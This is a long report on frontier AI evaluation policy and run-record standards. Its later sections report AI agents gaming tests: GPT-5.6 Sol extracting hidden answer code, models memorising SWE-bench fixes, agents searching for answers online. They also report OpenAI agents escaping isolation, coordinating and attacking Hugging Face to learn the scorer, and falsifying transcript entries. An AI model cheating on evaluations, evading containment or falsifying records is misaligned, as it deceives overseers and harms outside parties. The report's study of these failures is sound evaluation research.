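The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was apparently clearing partners before it had finished writing the rules. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably has few detailed rules on how to run and record a test, though those may be in other classified documents. Protect Democracy's narrowed request didn't cover test results, so it is unclear from the index whether the reviewers keep records of test runs.

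The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those grounds by early November. A White House spokesperson had earlier argued that even unclassified material doesn't need to be broadcast to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

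Some secrecy is easy to justify, because if the government published its cyber tests, developers would know what to train for and attackers might learn what a model can do. Semafor's *View* adds that critics may be imagining a more developed system than the government has, and that the review's main use may be to give officials early warning of new abilities. But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish its procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the review with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published the technical thresholds for those controls, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods classified, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to its product without seeing the government's tests.

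Five Democratic senators made a similar request in August, asking for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to models, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework set by law. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if an opaque American process could cut off their access without notice.

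The framework also depends heavily on a few officials. In November, Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross, who had carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Without a published text, outsiders won't know whether the standard changes under her.

### State laws and the White House accord

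California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets developers choose their own tests but requires them to follow the framework they publish. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of those assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

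Suppose the hypothetical developer with 50 cyber tasks includes that test and its 10-task threshold in its framework. If the model solved 11 tasks and the company released it to everyone anyway, California could seek a penalty. If the model solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, the company's position would depend on how it had worded its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to word it vaguely. The law doesn't let the state block a release because of a bad score, and it doesn't require the company to publish its run records.

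New York came closer to requiring records of evaluations. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing, and to keep those records while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after negotiating amendments that made it more like California's law, which has no equivalent rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

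Audits are another option, and are the subject of Illinois's SB 315. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures and kept the evidence, without retesting the model. This could catch a developer that ran two tests and reported only one. It would be less useful if the company carried out a badly designed test as promised.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. A pledge to work with an evaluator doesn't commit a company to act on the findings. A test under the accord would therefore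 not be official for any release decision unless another rule made it so.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, with more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times as much.

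The institute's findings appear in developers' own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the American centre. The American centre may have reported its findings privately, so this is a rough measure. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation elsewhere in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, so a finding can reach someone with power even though no law sets out what must happen next.

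This arrangement depends on access to models made mostly by American companies. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American officials could decide when the British institute may begin a test.

Australia's government has proposed AI Standards legislation, which parliament had not passed by 11 November 2026, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). Companies with advanced models would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The proposal gained support after an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Mills describes the testing rule both as a requirement for independent evaluations and as a duty to allow them. If the duty were only to allow evaluations, a company could comply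 without any taking place, if no evaluator had the money or staff to do one. Mills adds that the proposal doesn't specify which methods would be acceptable.

### Company frameworks and embedded evaluators

A developer's own policy usually provides the most direct link between a test and a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI runs automated tests that can indicate when a model may be approaching a threshold, and it can follow them with slower investigations by experts.

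Staff then write one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI arranges outside testing only if it judges that a release warrants it and that a good enough test is available. In the example of the 50 tasks, a group like this, whose members would all work for the company that wanted to sell the model, would decide whether nine or eleven was the better estimate, and it could reasonably call for more runs.

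Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model met the conditions for release. Both companies can amend their policies, so a test can lose its official status shortly before it would have affected a decision. A law like California's makes such changes more visible by requiring developers to publish and explain changes to their frameworks.

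In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced the field's first partnership with embedded evaluators. They come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was interested in a similar arrangement, and OpenAI's agreements with four evaluation groups followed in November. An embedded evaluator may be able to watch how a company chooses its model snapshot, how many runs it does and which results reach its leaders, none of which a tester can see in four days with a finished model.

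These arrangements give evaluators more information but not necessarily any authority. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An embedded evaluator's finding would become official if the company's framework required its leaders to respond to it before a release.

### Who should confer official status

Several groups want evaluators to work under common rules. Through its voluntary standard AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators to disclose how they worked and what conflicts of interest they had. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants regular outside audits of AI companies and has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, outsiders test a model with limited access, much as they do now. The highest level is meant to be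 reliable enough for an international treaty.

Common rules would make results easier to compare and give evaluators a reason to refuse bad terms. Evaluators now have little leverage. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

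SecureBio's test of Astra supports him. The group followed AEF-1 by disclosing the shortened schedule and reduced scope of its assessment, so readers could give the result less weight. But the disclosure didn't give SecureBio more time, and the model went on sale.

Developers also influence the tests in less obvious ways. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent verification, estimates that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Many of their staff know the people they assess. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked in the nuclear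 industry, told NPR that overlapping careers are probably unavoidable in work that needs such expertise.

A strict ban on past ties would therefore exclude many of the people who know how to elicit a model's abilities. A softer rule could limit only the most damaging ties, such as selling other services to the developer during an evaluation, though Accenture would have trouble meeting even that rule. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, suggested that universities, government agencies and civil society groups could add to the supply of evaluators.

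Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways for a state to give outside evaluators official standing. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency. SB 813, as introduced, went further by letting the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, who would then gain a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek outside scrutiny. However, the certifying bodies would have a reason to be lenient, since a developer could switch to a rival with easier requirements, so the state would have to watch these bodies closely.

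A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough to certify a model as safe. Semafor compares AI today to aviation in the 1920s, when reliable safety rules were still decades away. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. This is a good argument against a government seal that declares a model safe. It is a weaker argument against accrediting evaluators, because an accrediting body can check whether they had enough time, kept complete records and disclosed who paid them, even while the science of testing is immature.

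Leaving accreditation to a government carries the risk that officials will block the publication of results. The American centre had skilled staff, agreements with every major developer and no financial stake in the results, but no law of its own to protect it. By about a week after the June order, officials had stopped it from publishing. Members of Congress have drafted bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A law that protected its right to publish would make it harder for officials to suppress an unwelcome result.

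## What the record of an evaluation run must contain

An accrediting body must decide what a complete record contains before it can check whether an evaluator kept one. The EU Code leaves most of this unspecified, and the public announcements of the American testing agreements don't cover it. Researchers, standards bodies and government institutes have written their own lists, but most of these cover the published report rather than the run record behind it.

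### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released two scores on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with a harness called Standard and 99.9% with one called Provider Adapter.

The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which is the text a model can draw on at any moment. On a long task the context fills up, and only some of the text can be kept. The Standard harness doesn't depend on any one company's features, so ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on that harness as the score to compare with other models' scores. Anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with a competitor's score on the Standard harness couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the model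 and how much from OpenAI's software.

Someone ranking models needs the lower figure, but a regulator worried about what Astra can do would learn more from the higher one, provided that users can get the same features. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same distinction. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but to adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know how much it can do. Readers can't tell whether a tester made these adaptations unless the record includes the configuration.

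### The model and its settings

A run record should start with the exact identifier of the snapshot. Without it, a reader can't tell whether two scores belong to the same model, or whether the developer released the model it tested.

The International Network also wants evaluators to record which company hosted the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. A host might store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once. If the record doesn't name the host, a reader may attribute a fault in the service to the model. The network suggests trying a few tasks first and investigating if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

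The settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Higher effort usually raises both the score and the cost. If the tester doesn't record the effort level, nobody can rule out that a low score came from low effort.

A record also needs the full system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any task. A reader who can't see it won't know whether it contained a hint. The tester should also note which safeguards were on, since a model that refuses to write an exploit may get the same score as a model that can't.

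A random seed is a number that lets a computer repeat its random choices. Without it, nobody can repeat the same sampling or the same shuffling of the tasks. But a seed doesn't guarantee the same answers. A hosted model can give different ones even with the temperature at zero, partly because the host processes requests in batches. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, therefore argue that reproducibility can't mean identical outputs. They propose that testers fix the seeds and software versions for a first measurement, then vary the conditions and report how much the results change. If the hypothetical developer's model solves nine cyber tasks in one run and eleven in the next, both runs could be reproducible in this sense, but the developer would have to report the spread.

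### The harness, the tasks and the limits

Engineers usually identify a version of a harness by its commit hash, a code that stands for the exact state of the software. If the record lacks it, a reader can't tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because someone fixed a bug in the harness.

Task sets change too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that OpenAI used an altered version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, in its report on the o3 model. OpenAI had turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and a reader who saw only the name "ProtocolQA" would have no reason to suspect that the test had changed.

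The record should list the tools the model had and whether it could use the internet. A model with web access may find the answers to a public benchmark online, so a reader who doesn't know whether it had access can't judge whether a correct answer reflects ability or a search. The record should also give the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Without them, a reader can't distinguish a model that couldn't do the task from one that ran out of time or tokens.

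### What happened during the run

Inputs and outputs make up the largest part of a run record. For an agent, they include each command it gave and each reply it got from the test environment. The International Network wants evaluators to keep these in full, because summary figures such as average accuracy are not enough on their own. Without the full inputs and outputs, a reader couldn't discover that a model had passed by finding a solution file left on the test machine.

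If a second language model grades the answers, the network recommends keeping a separate log of the grader's work. A reader also needs to know the grader's version and rubric, because otherwise a switch to a stricter grader could make the tested model seem to have become worse.

Errors and exclusions can decide an official result. Suppose the harness crashes on three of the 50 cyber tasks and the model solves nine of the others. The developer leaves out the three crashes and reports "nine solved", which is below the threshold of ten. Without the crashes, the model could have solved anywhere from nine to twelve.

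In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable if it specifies the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable because a necessary one is missing. In this case, the claim that the model solved fewer than ten of 50 tasks would be undecidable until someone reran the three that crashed.

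The record should show retries. Rerunning a task after a crash is fair, but rerunning one because the model failed gives the model an extra attempt. A reader who sees only the final results can't tell which happened.

Zhao and colleagues also stress that a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could change it. An agent may report that it broke into a target machine, but the machine's own log is better evidence. For the same reason, the harness should write the run record, and the model should have no access to it.

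The record must also include the operator's name and the run's start and finish times. A later investigator needs the name to know whom to ask about an odd decision, and the times to check whether the run coincided with a fault at the host or came before or after a change to the model. The International Network adds a label for the run's purpose, such as debugging, development or final test. Testers should attach this label before they see the score, because a developer that can choose it afterwards could classify an unwelcome final test as debugging.

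### What the Inspect software saves

Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, saves much of this automatically. Each evaluation produces a log that shows whether the run succeeded, failed or stopped early. The log also records the task, the model, the settings, the limits, the code version, the overall scores, the number of tokens used, and the start and finish times.

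The log also has an entry for each attempt at each task, with the input, the exchange between the model and its tools, the final output, the expected answer, the score and any error. An auditor can use these entries to recalculate the overall score and examine any attempts that seem odd, which isn't possible with a system card that gives only a percentage.

The International Network recommends established evaluation frameworks such as Inspect or Moonshot, because testers who write their own harness are more likely to introduce errors. A shared format also makes the work easier for others to repeat. But the software records why somebody started a run only if they enter the reason, and a reader can't tell from one log whether the developer ran the same test last week and deleted the result.

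A good log also doesn't make a benchmark a good test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 existing tools and proposals and classifies Inspect as covering only run data. Information about how designers built a benchmark and what conclusions its scores can support has to come from elsewhere.

### What the reporting proposals require

A published report includes only part of the run record and is written for different readers. An auditor may want 250 transcripts, while a hospital manager choosing a supplier probably wants a page or two. Some details, particularly in biology and chemistry, are also too dangerous to publish.

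McCaslin and colleagues deal with that problem in STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which contributes a statement to the report. STREAM asks developers to report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the grading process, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also asks them to state which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks and say that it is for judging the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

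*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template covers who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. SecureBio could have used it to record its shortened schedule with Astra. For technical details, the paper refers readers to other guidance.

Evaluation Cards use software to collect information that is already public. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier forms and checklists created extra work and that few people used them. Their system combines descriptions of benchmarks with data about runs and models, and traces each score to a particular subset and metric. In one of their examples, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500. The system can collect only published information, and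 Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out decisions that rarely appear in public, such as pilot runs and changes made partway through a test.

The International Network's guide comes closest to describing a full run record, but it covers only automated tests, mostly of ability. It excludes agents, although many of its recommendations would suit them. This exclusion is a large gap because agents produce the longest and most complicated records. The guide is also only advice, and it doesn't say how long evaluators should keep their logs.

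The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three relevant drafts. The first, AI 800-2, sets out practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. The International Network built on this draft and took from it the principle that tests should support meaningful comparison.

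NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own goals. It covers whole AI systems, including agents. The published summary doesn't mention run records.

AI 300-1 is a template for public documents about models and datasets. The draft in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) requires enough information to identify the model, but its basic template makes the evaluation section optional. A more detailed default version recommends that section without requiring it, and makes information about third-party testing and the reliability of results optional. A developer could therefore follow the standard without publishing any test results.

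The draft also defines a model as its architecture and weights, which leaves out the filters and other software around it. This would exclude much of what separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that methods for documenting whole systems are less developed, and the draft invites reviewers to suggest a wider scope.

| Proposal | Source | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
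|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Model version, elicitation, grading, number of runs, meaning of the results | Full transcripts; it asks for one example task and response |
| Audit Cards | Staufer and colleagues | Evaluators' identity, access, pay and review | A technical list of its own |
| Evaluation Cards | Reuel and colleagues | Links between each score, its benchmark and its settings | Anything unpublished |
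| *Best Practice* | International Network | Full logs, versions, settings and the purpose of each run | Agents; how long to keep logs |
| AI 800-2 | NIST | Good practice for automated benchmarks | Any duty to comply |
| AI 200-2 | NIST | A method for designing assessments | Run records, judging by its summary |
| AI 300-1 | Amironesei and Dunietz | Identity of the model; evaluation optional or recommended | Whole systems |

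Of these, the International Network's guide would be the best starting point for a regulator writing a rule for run records, though the rule would also need to cover agents and set a retention period. For published reports, STREAM and Audit Cards work well together, because STREAM covers the test and Audit Cards cover the conditions in which people carried it out.

### How much developers publish

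Two groups have checked published reports against the reporting standards they proposed, and both found large gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on each part of their template, and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35). Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on how the developer chose and paid the evaluators.

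Standards varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measured disclosure, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed the work. All 20 reports came out before the EU Code, and practice may have improved since.

Reuel and colleagues studied a much larger collection of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, prompt template or maximum output length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of this information and the developers supplied none.

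Most scores have also had no independent check, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences may come from settings like the ones so often missing, but the missing data makes this hard to check.

These figures cover only public information, and a developer that publishes no temperature setting may still have it in a log. Most of the results in such a collection are also ordinary benchmark scores that nobody has tied to a release decision. The figures are still a bad sign for official evaluations, because a temperature setting is easy to publish and reveals nothing dangerous.

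### A minimum record for the fifty cyber tasks

Suppose the hypothetical developer allows its model five attempts at each of the 50 tasks and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A minimum record of the run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Final test for the release decision, labelled before the start |
| Model | Exact snapshot, host, and safeguards switched off |
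| Settings | Full system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and seed |
| Harness | Name and commit hash |
| Tasks | Version of the set and a list of all 50 |
| Tools and limits | Code interpreter, no internet; two hours and one million tokens per attempt |
| Inputs and outputs | All 250 transcripts, with every command and reply |
| Scoring | Version of the checking program and its verdict on each attempt |
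| Problems | Every error, retry and exclusion, with the reason and who approved it |
| Operator and times | Who started the run, when it began and when it ended |
| Related runs | Every other run of these tasks on this snapshot, including abandoned ones |

From the last entry, someone reading the record of the run with nine solved tasks would also learn about the run with eleven. The developer still has to decide in advance which result counts, for example by promising to act on the highest total from any completed final run.

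The developer also needs separate tasks for elicitation. If testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the prompts can end up suiting those tasks unusually well. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of a task set for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the final test. If the developer divided its 50 tasks this way, only 10 to 15 would remain for the final test, and a model would have to solve most or all of them to reach the threshold of ten. The developer would do better to write extra tasks for adjustments and keep all 50 for the final test. The record should include the settings the testers tried and rejected, so that a reader can judge whether they made a serious effort.

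### The cost of full records

Keeping all these records costs money, and small evaluators have little to spare. The International Network acknowledges that small evaluators may have to set priorities, but leaves open which items should come first. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change to a model can be prohibitively expensive. A long list of duties could also favour the largest companies, which can afford staff to handle them.

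Storage is probably the smallest cost of keeping these records. If each of the 250 attempts in the example produced a million tokens, at roughly four characters per token, the transcripts would take up about one gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. Copies of the test machines would need more space. Staff time costs more, because someone has to read the transcripts, investigate errors and remove secrets before anyone outside sees them. Software can help with the search, but the network advises checking the software's findings against human judgements on a sample.

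Record requirements can therefore be stricter when more depends on the result. A developer running a quick benchmark halfway through training could save the automatic log for a year and read it only if the score was surprising. For a test that decides whether a model goes on general sale, the developer could keep every record while the model is in use and for several years afterwards, and have independent reviewers read a large sample of them. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for models already in use, with continuous monitoring for some properties, periodic tests for others, and a formal reassessment after important changes.

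A developer should still save as much during a run that seems low-stakes as during any other, because it often can't tell beforehand which test will matter. A routine check may turn out to be the first sign of a dangerous ability, and the developer can't recreate a transcript that nobody saved. It can delete logs later if they prove unimportant.

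## What reading the records has revealed about reported scores

Saved transcripts help only if someone reads them. In several recent cases, evaluators who read them had to correct or withdraw a score, and in one case they couldn't settle on a score.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning.

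The records showed that the model had cheated on some tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

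| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

An evaluator who looked only at passes and failures would have reported the highest figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

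METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Discarding these attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so its upper limit rises to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

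METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below even the lower "High" level. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it relies more on the developer's own evidence than a successful independent test would have. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

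The hypothetical developer with 50 cyber tasks would face a similar choice if its model solved 12 and the transcripts showed cheating on three of them. If those three counted as failures, the total would fall to nine and the developer could release the model to everyone. That might be reasonable if the model had found an answer file left on the test machine. It would be a bad decision if the model had broken into the scoring software, because breaking into software is the ability the test is meant to measure. The developer's rules should specify how to treat both cases before the run starts.

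### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers came to report scores on it with most major releases.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

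They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. In one such problem, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

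OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could fairly solve any of those, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, only three percentage points above the record at the time. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, some of which may have tests that accept bad repairs.

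The models' reasoning also revealed a fault that inflates scores, which pass marks alone would not have shown. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had probably appeared in a particular later version of the software, which suggests that it had learned about the change in training.

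OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore lowered by one error and raised by another, and OpenAI did not publish a corrected figure. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. NeuronFeed, a news summary site, reports that OpenAI has since found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

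### What agents' logs contained

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000 and published the logs. They then examined 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a program that uses a language model to search for behaviour a researcher describes.

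The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in τ-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The benchmark's official software includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, and some of these were real tasks from the test. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent when they discovered this, and they threw out all of its results. They think they might have published inflated scores if they hadn't noticed.

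On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the correct answers online eight times instead of working them out. In about 40% of failed attempts on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the agent might still have failed without the obstacle, by making a mistake later.

The logs also showed that failures with the same score differed greatly. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card. A company choosing an agent would care a great deal about the difference.

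In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to τ-bench Airline with 13 models. They looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models judged whether failed attempts deserved to pass, and the researchers then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

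Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 score, which counts only success on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so almost all of the increase comes from dropping tasks that hardly any agent could pass. The higher figure describes the agents more fairly, but it doesn't show how they would do on repaired versions of the 25 removed tasks. The language models also had instructions to consider only failed attempts, so they could find good work that the grader had marked wrong, but not bad work that it had marked right.

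Kirgis and colleagues also looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

Other evaluators have had similar cases. A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. Overly strict checking of numbers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific papers, by 17%. Scores can also be too high. A METR study found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench.

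One reasonable objection to this work is that designers should simply write better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the experience with SWE-bench Verified supports them, since three experts had approved each of its problems. Another reasonable objection is that a success should count however the agent achieved it. That may be true of a finished job, but a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will perform in other settings, where it won't have an answer key.

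### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and how much they trust them.

Broken tasks had distorted scores in other benchmarks, but they contributed to a real attack when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym. Each task is to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, which the benchmark's designers estimate is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.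 METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed with an improperly obtained answer, and someone would have had to read the transcript to find out.

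The investigators had a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They could trace each message to the agents that wrote and read it, and so work out which agents had organised the attack and why others had joined.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against exact times OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

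They also tested whether their records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified entries. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

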